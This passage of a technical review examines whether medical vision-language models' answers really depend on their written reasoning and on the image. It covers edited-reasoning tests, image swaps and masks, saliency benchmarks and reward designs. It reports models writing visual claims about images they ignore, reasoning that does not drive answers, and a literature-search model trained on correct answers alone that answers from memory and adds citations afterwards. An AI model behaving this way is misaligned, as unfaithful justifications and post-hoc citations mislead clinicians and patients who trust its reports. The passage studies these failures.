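$$\mathrm{MFS}=\frac{N_{\text{implied answer}}}{N_{\text{eligible}}}$$

In each case, the experimenters compare the model's answer with the one it gives when they insert its original reasoning in the same way. As a further control, they insert a paraphrase with the same clinical content, which should not change the answer.

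### Results for two models

*Position, Not Provenance* tested LLaVA-Med 1.5 and MedGemma 4B on 1,000 questions each from VQA-RAD. The main results come from just over 500 closed questions per model, nearly all of them yes-or-no.

| | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma 4B |
|---|---|---|
| MFS, text inserted as outside evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| MFS, text inserted as the model's own words | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| Answers changed by a paraphrase, as evidence | 1.7% | 2.8% |
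| Answers changed by a paraphrase, as own words | 3.3% | 0.5% |

Paraphrases had little effect, so the models were responding to the clinical content of the edits. But LLaVA-Med appears mostly to ignore its reasoning under one insertion method and mostly to follow it under the other, so an MFS means little unless the insertion method is known.

The paper attributes the difference to the position of the text, but the prompts also contain different instructions. The evidence prompt includes an instruction to rely only on the text, while the own-words prompt includes one to reason only from the image. Removing the instruction to rely only on the text reduced the share of answers changed by the edited evidence from 55.9% to 46.9% for MedGemma, but barely affected it for LLaVA-Med (36.3% to 38.0%).

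LLaVA-Med's 73.5% is also less impressive than it looks. Its reasoning averaged 10.7 words and did not follow the requested format, so the experimenters had to separate the justification from the answer. One example, "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image", already contains the answer if the question is whether the heart is enlarged. To follow an edited version of it, the model only has to stay consistent with the previous sentence, which is much easier than working through several steps.

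### Source labels and a missing image

The experimenters then inserted identical edited text under each of four labels, this time without telling the models to rely on it. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the text implied.

| Label | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma 4B |
|---|---|---|
| "Evidence" | 34.3% | 46.9% |
| "A senior radiologist's note" | 24.2% | 46.1% |
| "A medical student's note" | 24.0% | 42.5% |
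| "Your own earlier finding" | 16.0% | 45.9% |

MedGemma followed evidence attributed to the student slightly less often than evidence attributed to the senior radiologist. LLaVA-Med showed no difference between the two, but it followed both less often than unattributed evidence. EchoBench could not isolate the effect of the speaker because its prompts also varied the argument.

Telling LLaVA-Med that the text was its own finding (16.0%) had the opposite effect from putting the text where the model's own reasoning belongs (73.5%). A developer whose system summarises earlier turns with "you previously found" can't assume that the model will treat the summary like its own reasoning.

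Replacing the image with a grey rectangle made both models follow the edited evidence more often, raising the share of changed answers from 36.3% to 38.7% for LLaVA-Med and from 55.9% to 68.3% for MedGemma. A model that uses the image should rely more on the text without it, because nothing then contradicts the edit. The small increase for LLaVA-Med suggests that the image had little effect on whether it followed the edit, although the prompt in this test told both models to use only the text.

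### Left and right

The scores also depended on which detail the edit changed.

| Detail changed | LLaVA-Med, evidence | LLaVA-Med, own words | MedGemma, evidence | MedGemma, own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence or absence | 42.4% | 86.0% | 71.9% | 74.3% |
| Size | 17.5% | 72.5% | 44.8% | 63.5% |
| Location | 28.6% | 54.5% | 47.2% | 42.1% |
| Density | 23.5% | 47.1% | 36.7% | 38.5% |
| Side (laterality) | 3.4% | 17.2% | 26.3% | 47.4% |

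In three of the four columns, the models followed edits to laterality least often, although *Position, Not Provenance* describes this as true throughout. When the text appeared as MedGemma's own words, the model followed edits to density and location even less often. In the invented example, then, LLaVA-Med would probably still answer "yes" after reading that the fluid was on the right. Confusing left and right can lead to treatment on the wrong side of the body.

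The laterality figures come from only 29 items for LLaVA-Med and 38 for MedGemma. GPT-4o-mini made the edits, checked that each changed a single detail and generated the implied answers, and no clinician reviewed its work. Some of the apparent failures may therefore be GPT-4o-mini's errors. For example, if it wrongly marked an answer as needing to change when a finding moved from left to right, a model that correctly kept its answer would count as decoupled.

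Presence-or-absence edits made up about 60% of LLaVA-Med's eligible items in the own-words test and about 42% of MedGemma's. They are also the easiest to follow on a yes-or-no question, so they raise the overall scores considerably.

### What a followed edit shows

When a model follows an edit, the inserted text was able to determine the answer. It doesn't follow that the original text determined the original answer. Let $a(x,c)$ be the model's answer to image $x$ with its own reasoning $c$, and let $\tilde{c}$ be the edited reasoning. CoT-Mediate compares

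$$a(x,c)\quad\text{with}\quad a(x,\tilde{c})$$

Whether the model needed its reasoning at all depends on a different comparison, in which $\varnothing$ stands for no reasoning:

$$a(x,c)\quad\text{with}\quad a(x,\varnothing)$$

*Position, Not Provenance* also reports this comparison, using the evidence prompt. Without any reasoning, LLaVA-Med gave the same answer on 89.5% of the eligible items and MedGemma on 82.0%. The image and the question were therefore usually enough to produce the original answer, even though a contradictory sentence could often overturn it.

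Ordinary runs provide stronger evidence that reasoning can change a medical VLM's answers, though not for the better. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) compared models' answers to SLAKE questions with and without reasoning first. For the last two columns, the prompt also marked the relevant region and included an expert's description.

| Model | Direct | Reasoning first | Direct, with expert help | Reasoning first, with expert help |
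|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.9% | 66.2% | 84.4% | 84.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 74.0% | 68.7% | 85.1% | 85.3% |
| Lingshu-7B | 82.0% | 75.8% | 85.6% | 85.8% |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 87.4% | 63.2% | 88.5% | 77.9% |

Every model was less accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, and expert help removed this loss for all but Hulu-Med. The models probably misdescribed the image and then based their answers on those descriptions. If so, their written reasoning did affect their answers, but made them less accurate.

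The mediation score has a similar problem, because it counts a model as faithful for following text that the image contradicts. Edited evidence overturned 86 of LLaVA-Med's 265 correct answers and 172 of MedGemma's 374. A clinician would not want a model with access to the image to abandon a correct answer because of contradictory text. This behavior resembles the failure that Ahmed and colleagues found with forged prescriptions.

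Ideally, a model would notice the conflict and correct the reasoning before answering. CoT-Mediate can't detect this because it lets the model write only the answer. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) started the reasoning of general-purpose VLMs with a misleading statement about an everyday image and let the models continue. Closed commercial models often pointed out the misleading context and sometimes corrected themselves. Some open models instead chose the right option after reasoning that supported a wrong one, which would have misled a reader who relied on the reasoning. The open models that resisted the misleading text best also contradicted themselves most.

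Contradictions also occur without tampering. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) asked models how much of an object must be a given colour for the object to count as that colour, then showed them partly coloured drawings. For objects with a familiar colour, GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases. In one case, it set a threshold of 50% and described an apple as mostly white, but still answered "red". People given the same task followed their own rules, except that they overestimated how much of the object was coloured. A medical model biased towards a certain finding might likewise describe an image that doesn't show the finding and then report it anyway, but this experiment did not test that.

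### Larger reasoning models

LLaVA-Med and MedGemma 4B are small, and neither was built to reason at length. The tests on larger models mostly use text-only medical questions, and their results differ from CoT-Mediate's.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models, including GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two open models trained for reasoning. They cut the models' written reasoning in half, deleted or swapped steps, replaced a decisive word or added a filler sentence, then let the model continue. For 11 of the 14 models, average accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points. GPT-4o's accuracy was 85% both before and after the edits.

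They also edited the questions. When "acute mountain sickness" became "chronic mountain sickness", Llama 3.1 8B still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the answer nor the relevant wording in the reasoning. Two clinicians found the original answer still defensible for almost all the edited questions they reviewed, so the answer often didn't need to change. But reasoning that is supposed to come from the question should at least mention the new detail.

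Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning it doesn't drive the answer. They distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning, which also misdescribes what did drive the answer. Their results don't necessarily conflict with CoT-Mediate's. A model can recover from a deleted step by using the question, whereas CoT-Mediate inserts a direct contradiction and requires an immediate answer. Average accuracy can also stay the same when some answers become correct and others become incorrect.

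In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 leading models. On medical exam questions, the deletions changed fewer than 2% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers, compared with 24% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 48% for Grok-4 in its reasoning mode. A low figure is hard to interpret because other sentences may contain the same information.

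Transplanting a model's own reasoning avoids artificial edits. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added a sentence to each of 8,627 questions. The sentence either gave false evidence for a wrong option or asserted that the option was correct. The table shows how often the models chose that option.

| Model | False evidence | Bare assertion |
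|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 63% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% |

The source of an assertion affected GPT-5.4's answers far more than the labels had affected MedGemma's. An assertion from an authority raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong option by 71 points, while the same assertion from a patient raised it by only 4.

Linzmayer and Elhadad then took 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 14B had chosen the wrong option without mentioning the added sentence in its reasoning. They cut the reasoning off at various points, attached the part before the cut to the question without the added sentence, and sampled the answer 30 times. Any remaining bias towards the wrong option therefore had to come from the reasoning. The probability of the wrong answer typically reached 50% about a third of the way through the reasoning when the added sentence had given false evidence,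 and nearly three-quarters of the way through when it had been a bare assertion.

In these cases, text the model itself had written could produce the wrong answer even without the sentence that had misled it. This is closer to showing what happened in the original run, but it comes from one fairly small model. There was also no comparison with reasoning from clean questions, so part of the late rise may only reflect models stating their conclusions near the end.

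In the same experiment, another model was given guidance on what to look for. It caught 78% of the corrupted decisions, with 5% false alarms, when it could read an open model's reasoning, but at most 32% when it could read only the visible responses. Developers of the leading commercial models usually withhold the full reasoning, so a hospital that uses one would have only the responses to check.

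### Does reinforcement learning make reasoning more faithful?

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempts and training favours those that earn a reward. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a correct guess with bad reasoning earns the same reward as a well-reasoned correct answer. None of the following studies tests a medical VLM by editing its reasoning both before and after such training, so the evidence for medical imaging is indirect.

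Basu and Chakraborty argue that reinforcement learning makes a model's answer depend on its written reasoning, because removing a step changed the answers of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 much more often than those of most other models, at least outside medicine. But these two models also differ from the others in many other ways. The classification is also partly circular, since xAI has not disclosed how it trained Grok-4's reasoning mode, and the paper used the model's behaviour to class it as not trained with reinforcement learning.

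Comparisons of models during training mostly find the opposite. Zhao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised accuracy on visual questions, but the written reasoning matched the answer less often. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that such training does not generally make reasoning more important to the answer. Models could solve many of its test problems without writing any reasoning, so they could improve without learning to use it. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) cites several other studies with similar findings. All of this work is outside medicine.

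The medical studies measure related properties, such as whether a model's answer depends on the image. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) compared versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 400 questions about medical images. Reinforcement learning on images and text raised accuracy from 56.5% to 58.8%, but the share of answers that changed when the correct image was swapped for another fell from 48.2% to 39.8%. The trained model still made claims about what it saw, even when the swap did not change its answer. In another test on 400 medical questions, *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) found no significant change in accuracy or visual grounding from reinforcement learning, so it is uncertain how large the effect is, or whether it exists.

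Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, found a clearer effect in a text-only model that searches medical literature and cites what it finds. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims without a citation that supported them rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. The model had learned to answer from memory and add citations afterwards. They then changed the main part of the reward to

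$$R=r_{\text{correct}}\times g$$

where $r_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $g$ is 1 only if the cited passages support every claim. A correct answer with one unsupported claim therefore earns nothing from this term. With this and some smaller terms that reward good searches and well-supported claims, unsupported claims fell to 4.7% and accuracy was 75.1%.

For VLMs, *Faithful GRPO* (2026) similarly adds constraints on consistency and visual grounding, and reports that consistency, grounding and accuracy all improved on non-medical spatial questions. Zhao and colleagues restored agreement between reasoning and answers by rewarding it. But when they combined this reward with training on misleading captions, the models sometimes reverted to shortcuts. These rewards make the text better supported or more consistent with the answer, but a model could still earn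 them by choosing an answer first and then writing a well-supported case for it.

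## Testing whether the answer depends on the image

A model's answer can follow from its written reasoning even if the findings in that reasoning did not come from the scan. To learn whether the scan affected the answer, a researcher has to keep the question the same and change the image. Accuracy can't replace this test, because a model can score well without using the image if its usual answer is correct for most of the test set. For example, a model that always answers "yes" gets 100% if every X-ray in the set shows the finding in question.

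*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* tested eight systems with public weights. Five received an X-ray and a question. Two language models received only the question, and a simple classifier built on the image encoder Rad-DINO received only the X-ray. Of the 2,548 yes-or-no questions, 452 were about findings that radiologists had marked with a box, so the right answer was always "yes". Another 1,400 were split between 650 whose right answer was "yes" and 750 whose right answer was "no". The other 696 quoted a sentence from a report, usually with an error added, and asked whether it described the X-ray.

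MedGemma 27B, which can process images but received only the questions, scored 91.8% on the marked findings. That was 4.5 points higher than Gemma-4-26B, the most accurate of the five systems that received both the X-ray and the question. MedGemma reached this score by answering "yes" to 92.6% of all questions about findings. On the 1,400 mixed questions it scored 46.4%, while always answering "no" would score 53.6%. Its overall score of 55.3% leaves out 251 questions it declined to answer. Counting those as wrong lowers the score to 49.8%, which is still higher than the scores of two of the five systems that received the X-ray.

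### Swapping the X-ray

For each of the 1,852 questions about findings, the audit replaced the X-ray twice, once with an X-ray from another patient with the same label for the finding (the same-label swap) and once with one from a patient with the opposite label (the opposite-label swap). If a model correctly answers "yes" when asked about a pneumothorax, it should still answer "yes" for another patient with a pneumothorax and "no" for a patient without one.

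The results cover only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original X-ray. The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the percentage of these answers that stay the same after the same-label swap. The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the percentage that change after the opposite-label swap. The swap specificity premium (SSP) combines them:

$$\mathrm{SSP}=\mathrm{OFR}-(100-\mathrm{UAR})$$

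MedGemma 1.5 4B kept 76.1% of its correct answers after the same-label swap and changed 53.5% after the opposite-label swap, so its premium is 53.5 − (100 − 76.1) = 29.6. The subtraction removes changes that occur only because the picture is different. A model has a premium of 0 if it never changes its answer or changes it equally often after both swaps.

The premium also depends on accuracy on the replacement X-rays. MedGemma 1.5 averaged 64.8% across the two kinds (76.1% on one and 53.5% on the other), while a model that ignored the image would average 50%.

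In the table, the last column covers the 1,976 questions that nobody could answer reliably without the X-ray.

| System | UAR | OFR | SSP | Accuracy, all questions | Balanced accuracy, image needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rad-DINO classifier (image only) | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 | 72.2* | 66.0* |
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 | 68.8 | 63.4 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 | 58.2 | 57.4 |
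| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 | 65.0 | 61.0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 | 46.6 | 48.9 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100 | 0 | 0 | 47.9 | 50.0 |
| MedGemma 27B (question only) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 55.3 | 53.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (question only) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 40.7 | 43.3 |

*Questions about findings only. Gemma-4's premium differs slightly from the formula because it declined some questions.

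The audit divides the systems into three groups. The first four used the image, since their premiums were clearly above zero. LLaVA-Med ignored it, and the two models that received only the question had no image to use. Mistral-Small-4 was unstable, changing its answers about as often when the label stayed the same as when it was reversed. Each of the eight systems fell into the same group on 1,380 questions about CheXpert X-rays.

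Even the four systems that used the image kept about half of their correct answers when the correct answer for the new X-ray was the opposite. They changed 66.7% to 91.6% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation, but three of them changed only 2.3% to 5.7% of those about atelectasis.

On the report sentences, Gemma-4 and Qwen3-VL had almost the same balanced accuracy as MedGemma 27B did without the X-ray (differences of 0.9 and 0.6 points). On this evidence, a hospital would have little reason to use Gemma-4 or Qwen3-VL to check reports against X-rays.

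The audit matched the replacement X-rays only on the label, so a swap could also change the medical devices, other diseases and direction of the X-ray beam. A model might correctly switch from "yes" to "no" because the new patient has no chest drain. When the audit used only replacements taken from the same direction as the original, premiums for the models that used the image ranged from 16.1 to 33.5, and the groups stayed the same. The labels also came from software that reads reports and makes errors.

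### Removing the X-ray

A simpler test is to remove the image and measure how far accuracy falls. The audit also did this, replacing every X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Whenever Gemma-4, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma 1.5 answered a question about a finding without the real X-ray, they answered "no", so their accuracy was the share of answered questions whose correct answer was "no". More healthy patients in the test set would have raised that accuracy and made the same models seem to depend less on the image.

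The result also depends on what replaces the X-ray. With no image, Qwen3-VL answered "yes" to 30.5% of the questions and kept 64.3% of its correct answers, while Gemma-4 declined to answer any of them. When the replacement was the cat photograph, 1,562 of Gemma-4's responses stated that the image did not show a chest. Both kinds of response are sensible without an X-ray, but they reveal little about how Gemma-4 uses one when it is present.

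### Covering the marked region

The audit tested whether the models used the right part of the X-ray by blacking out the box that radiologists had drawn around the finding. As a control, it blacked out an area of the same size elsewhere, usually the mirror image of the box on the other side of the chest. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that changed.

| System | Marked region covered | Control region covered | Difference |
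|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 33.5 | 15.3 | 18.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8 | 9.6 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5 | 13.5 | 4.0 |
| Rad-DINO classifier | 6.3 | 2.8 | 3.5 |

The Rad-DINO classifier responded best to the swaps but was the least affected by the masks. It may have used evidence outside the boxes, either other signs of the same disease or something that merely accompanies it. The boxes were also unreliable. Two radiologists reviewed 120 of them, and one judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, while the other judged that only 47 did.

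It is also unclear how many answers should change when the marked region is covered. When radiologists took the same test, one changed 38.4% of their correct answers and another changed 13.3%. The rates for the three language systems that used the image were between these figures.

Confidence did not help identify the answers that depended on the marked region. Qwen3-VL's average confidence was 82.3% for correct answers that changed when the region was covered and 93.5% for those that stayed the same.

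On 200 X-rays, half with the finding and half without, two of the radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The radiologists had the advantage of sharper images (512 × 512 pixels instead of 224 × 224). The systems that used the image had trouble mainly with false alarms, answering "yes" for 40% to 49% of the X-rays without the finding. On a second set of 80 X-rays, all of which showed the finding, three radiologists scored 58.8%, 73.8% and 81.3%. LLaVA-Med scored 100% by answering "yes" every time, and MedGemma 27B scored 83.8% without seeing the X-rays.

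### Describing findings that don't affect the answer

A model that ignores the image can still write as if it had examined it. Zafar and colleagues measured how often this happens, using 100 questions from each of four collections of medical images. They put each question to the model with the right image, a plain grey one and a "shuffled" one. Their hallucinated visual reasoning rate (HVRR) is the share of responses that describe something in the image although the answer is the same with the right image and the shuffled one:

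$$\mathrm{HVRR}=P(\text{visual claim and }a_{\text{real}}=a_{\text{shuffled}})$$

Software counted a statement as a visual claim if it used words such as "visible", "left" or "mild" and added information not in the question. The table compares the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two versions that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning.

| Version | Responses with a visual claim | HVRR | Unchanged answers among responses with a claim |
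|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68% | 38% | 54.5% |
| Trained on text-only questions | 74% | 40% | 53.4% |
| Trained on questions with images | 70% | 43% | 60.9% |

The version of the model trained on questions with images gave answers that depended less on the images, but it described them no less often. This mismatch was worst on VQA-RAD, where 69.6% of that version's responses with a visual claim had an answer that did not change with the image. In one case, a chest X-ray replaced the CT scan for a question about whether the liver was normal. The version trained on text noted that a chest X-ray does not show the liver in detail, but still described the liver's size and shape as normal.

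After the image is swapped, the same answer may still be correct. If both images show a healthy liver, "normal" is right for both, but the test would count it as a hallucination even if the model based its answer on the images. Swapping in an image with the opposite label avoids this problem because the correct answer always changes.

It is also unclear what the shuffled images were. Zafar and colleagues describe them as other images from the same collection. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, by an overlapping team, describes them as the original images cut into patches and rearranged. It reports matching results for the same three models, so the two papers seem to rely on the same runs and do not provide independent evidence about reinforcement learning.

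Different measures can also give opposite results. After training on questions with images, shuffling the images lowered accuracy on VQA-RAD by 17 points instead of 9, which suggests greater dependence on the image. But shuffling also changed fewer answers, 29% instead of 43%. Accuracy can fall further with fewer changes because some changes correct wrong answers and offset the harmful ones. After training, a larger share of the changes were harmful.

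### Do saliency maps show the evidence?

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led to a prediction. Comparing the map with a radiologist's box is a poor test, since the model may have used something outside the box. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* created a benchmark, MedGround-Bench, that first checks whether the model's answer depends on the box. For each of six models, a question had to pass three checks:

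1. The model correctly answers that a finding is present.
2. The answer changes when RadEdit removes the finding from the marked region.
3. The answer stays the same when RadEdit alters everything outside that region.

Only about 5% of model-question pairs passed all three checks. On ImaGenome, one of the three source collections, Gemma 3 4B answered 84.7% of the questions correctly but passed all three checks on only 3.0%. Every question was about a finding that was present, so a model that tended to answer "yes" would often be correct. However, some of the failures may have occurred because the edits left part of the finding behind, or because there was further evidence outside the box.

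The benchmark tested 11 existing methods. Some use the model's attention weights, which control how much information one token takes from another. Others calculate how sensitive the answer is to each part of the image, prompt the model to draw a box, or cover parts of the image and measure the effect. *Precision* is the share of the highlighted area that lies inside the expert's region, and *recall* is the share of the expert's region that the method highlights. *Overlap* is again the area shared by the two regions as a percentage of their combined area. The table gives the results for models that answered without writing out their reasoning.

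| Method | Precision, ImaGenome | Recall, ImaGenome | Overlap, ImaGenome | Overlap, VinDr-CXR | Overlap, PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 48.2 | 19.1 | 15.9 | 6.9 | 14.3 |
| Attention rollout | 12.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Relevance propagation | 22.6 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.3 | 99.9 | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 44.8 | 80.6 | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
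| Grad-CAM++ | 44.4 | 65.4 | 30.5 | 7.4 | 18.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 46.4 | 13.5 | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
| Asking the model for a box | 15.2 | 17.7 | 8.2 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| The same, refined by MedSAM | 46.6 | 74.6 | 37.6 | 8.3 | 21.8 |
| Occlusion | 60.3 | 36.7 | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| RISE | 50.4 | 24.2 | 19.2 | 10.1 | 16.8 |
| **MedFocus (new)** | **64.7** | 80.1 | **54.3** | **14.9** | **33.0** |

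Gradient-weighted attention has a recall of almost 100%, but a box around the whole image would do as well. If the expert's region covers 8% of an X-ray, a box around the whole image has a recall of 100%, and its precision and overlap are both 8%. Gradient-weighted attention showed the same pattern on VinDr-CXR, with a recall of 100.0% and a precision and overlap of 7.7%. Although it highlighted nearly everything, it had the highest overlap of the 11 methods on ImaGenome and PadChest-GR.

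The benchmark converted every saliency map to boxes with the same threshold, which may have been unfair to some methods. Choosing the best threshold for each of three methods raised their average overlap from 13–20% to 25–26%, still below MedFocus's average of 37.9%.

### MedFocus: naming the region that matters

MedFocus, which the same paper introduced, tests named parts of the anatomy instead of individual pixels.

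1. It takes a normal X-ray on which 11 regions, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart, are already marked. It maps these regions onto the patient's X-ray, and MedSAM sharpens their edges.
2. It blacks out a box around each region in turn, and around some combinations, such as both lungs.
3. Each time, it measures how much less probable the model's original output has become.
4. It reports the region with the largest effect, both as a box and by name.

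The score for region $c$ is

$$\Delta_c=\sum_t\max\!\big(0,\;\log p(y_t\mid x)-\log p(y_t\mid x_c)\big)$$

where $y_t$ is a token of the original output, $x$ the X-ray and $x_c$ the X-ray with the region covered. The probabilities also depend on the question and the preceding tokens. Suppose a model answers "yes" with a probability of 0.90. Covering the heart lowers the probability to 0.30 and covering the left lung lowers it to 0.80, so the scores are 1.10 and 0.12, and MedFocus names the heart. If no region reduces the probability by more than a quarter, MedFocus returns the whole image.

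When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can also divide the score among the words. In one example, early phrases depended on the lungs in general, and later, more specific phrases depended on the outline of the heart.

MedFocus was the best method on all three collections, but its regions are large. Its overlap with the experts' boxes on VinDr-CXR was only 14.9%, and naming the left lung does not tell a clinician where in the lung a nodule is. The benchmark's largest group of direct-answer cases also came from ImaGenome, which supplied MedFocus's list of regions. The three checks don't rule out that other parts of the image matter, so a method loses points if it identifies a second genuine cause.

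### Erasing a finding, with a matching control

An edit can change a model's answer simply because the image looks edited. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, a November 2026 paper, controls for this by editing each image twice. One edit erases the lesion. The other uses the same tool and a mask of the same shape on healthy-looking tissue elsewhere and leaves the lesion intact. The evidence sensitivity gap (ESG) compares how often the model stops reporting the lesion:

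$$\mathrm{ESG}=P(\text{absent or referred}\mid\text{lesion erased})-P(\text{absent or referred}\mid\text{control edit})$$

"Referred" means the model passes the case to a clinician. If a model denies the lesion or refers the case in 60 of 100 cases where the lesion was erased and 12 of 100 where it was intact, its ESG is 0.48. A model that reacts only to signs of editing would score about 0.

The nine leading commercial models that still reported 41.1% to 61.6% of erased findings had ESGs of 0.269 to 0.470. Gemini 4 Argon did best. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported only 5.5% of the erased lesions, but it answered only 14.4% of the questions correctly when the lesion was still there, and its ESG was 0.146.

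These figures depend on the lesions having been fully erased. Two trainee physicians examined 128 of the images without knowing which had been edited. They were barely better than chance at spotting the edits, but they reported the finding in 35 of 64 readings of erased images (55%). Some of these reports were probably mistakes, since the trainees also reported findings in 23 of 64 readings of images that had never contained a lesion (36%). In the rest, they may have been responding to signs the edit left behind, such as swelling around a tumour.

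The evidence is best for colonoscopy, where the trainees reported about as many findings on images with the lesion erased as on lesion-free ones. On 83 images, the nine models found 96% of the polyps before editing and still reported 45% of them afterwards. The paper attributes these false reports largely to models answering from the question instead of the image.

### Stable wrong answers

A hospital that uses a model also needs to know which individual answers to doubt. One common method asks the same question several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a warning. This fails if the model makes the same mistake every time. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, call this "stable wrongness". They tested seven VLMs on yes-or-no questions from three collections, with these average results:

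| Image supplied | Accuracy | Confidence | Same answer as with the real image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 76.2% | 87.1% | n/a |
| None | 54.4% | 79.0% | 60.4% |
| Black | 54.0% | 79.4% | 57.3% |
| Another patient's | 56.0% | 90.1% | 61.9% |

The models were more confident with another patient's image than with the right one. Unrelated yes-or-no answers would agree about half the time, so the last column is less alarming than it looks.

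To flag likely errors, Wu and colleagues developed Counterfactual Answer Sensitivity (CAS). It runs the model again with no image, a black image, a noisy one and a blurred one, and measures how its preference for the original answer changes. The most useful measurement is the change in the answer's lead over the alternative:

$$b=\log\frac{p_{\text{altered}}(\text{answer})}{p_{\text{altered}}(\text{alternative})}-\log\frac{p_{\text{real}}(\text{answer})}{p_{\text{real}}(\text{alternative})}$$

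Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 with the real image and 0.60 with a black one. Then $b$ is 0.41 − 4.60, or −4.19, so the image contributed most of the log-odds in favor of "yes". If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.80, $b$ is only −0.81. A logistic regression, trained on questions with known answers, combines several such measurements into a risk score.

CAS distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.736. P(True), which uses the model's own estimate of whether its answer is right, averaged 0.616, and the best of the related methods based on repeated sampling averaged 0.586. Among answers that repeated sampling had rated as reliable, 31.8% of those CAS rated as risky were wrong, compared with 11.1% of the rest.

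Checking whether the answer changed when the image was removed was almost useless for finding errors (AUROC 0.538). The answers CAS rated riskiest stayed the same less often than those it rated safest (51.0% against 61.3%). An answer that stays the same without the image is therefore not especially likely to be wrong. CAS may also work partly because it reflects the model's ordinary confidence, since an answer can lose a large lead over the alternatives only if it had one with the image.

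### Training models to use the image

If rewarding correct answers alone weakens visual grounding, an obvious remedy is to reward dependence on the image as well. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* introduced CORAL, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained in this way. For each training question, software finds a very similar image for which the right answer is different. The reward is

$$r=\mathbf{1}[\text{answer correct}]+0.5\times\mathbf{1}[\text{answer changes with the similar image}]$$

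A correct answer earns 1.5 if it changes with the image and 1 if it does not. A wrong answer that changes still earns 0.5, so the bonus rewards any change, whether or not the answer is right.

| | Original | Reinforcement learning with images | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, real image | 56.5% | 58.8% | 63.3% |
| Accuracy, blank image | 43.5% | 46.3% | 51.0% |
| Accuracy, no image | 34.5% | 54.8% | 50.8% |
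| Answers changed by shuffling | 48.2% | 39.8% | 30.2% |

CORAL was 6.7 points more accurate than the original model, and the share of questions answered wrongly with the real image but correctly with a shuffled one fell from 14% to 6%. But its gain over the original model was even larger with a blank image, and its answers changed less often when the image was shuffled, which the paper acknowledges as an unfavourable result. Three of the four test collections also supplied training material. The results show that CORAL is more accurate, but not that it depends more on the image.

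*Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* added a similar training signal to its own model, but the ESG did not improve reliably. The model could already distinguish the substitute images from the originals so easily that the extra signal had almost nothing to correct.

Training on images with erased lesions worked much better. The paper's own model, MedScope-4B, was trained on original images, images with erased lesions, control edits and healthy images. It still reported 9.6% of erased lesions and had an ESG of 0.758. In an early training stage, leaving out the edited images lowered the ESG from 0.741 to 0.279.

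The control edits were essential because a version trained on erased lesions without them learned to treat edited images as having no lesion. When an unfamiliar tool altered another part of the image and left the lesion in place, this version reported 43.2% of the lesions as absent. With control edits in training, the figure was between 16.0% and 23.2%.

Attempts to improve the model further mostly changed how readily it reported a lesion. The paper tried 12 changes to the training or the system and 270 rules for deciding when to answer or refer a case, and none reliably improved its ability to tell erased lesions from intact ones. For the decision rules, there is a mathematical limit. If $S$ is the information a rule uses, such as the model's confidence, then

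$$\mathrm{ESG}\le \mathrm{TV}\big(P(S\mid\text{erased}),\,P(S\mid\text{control})\big)$$

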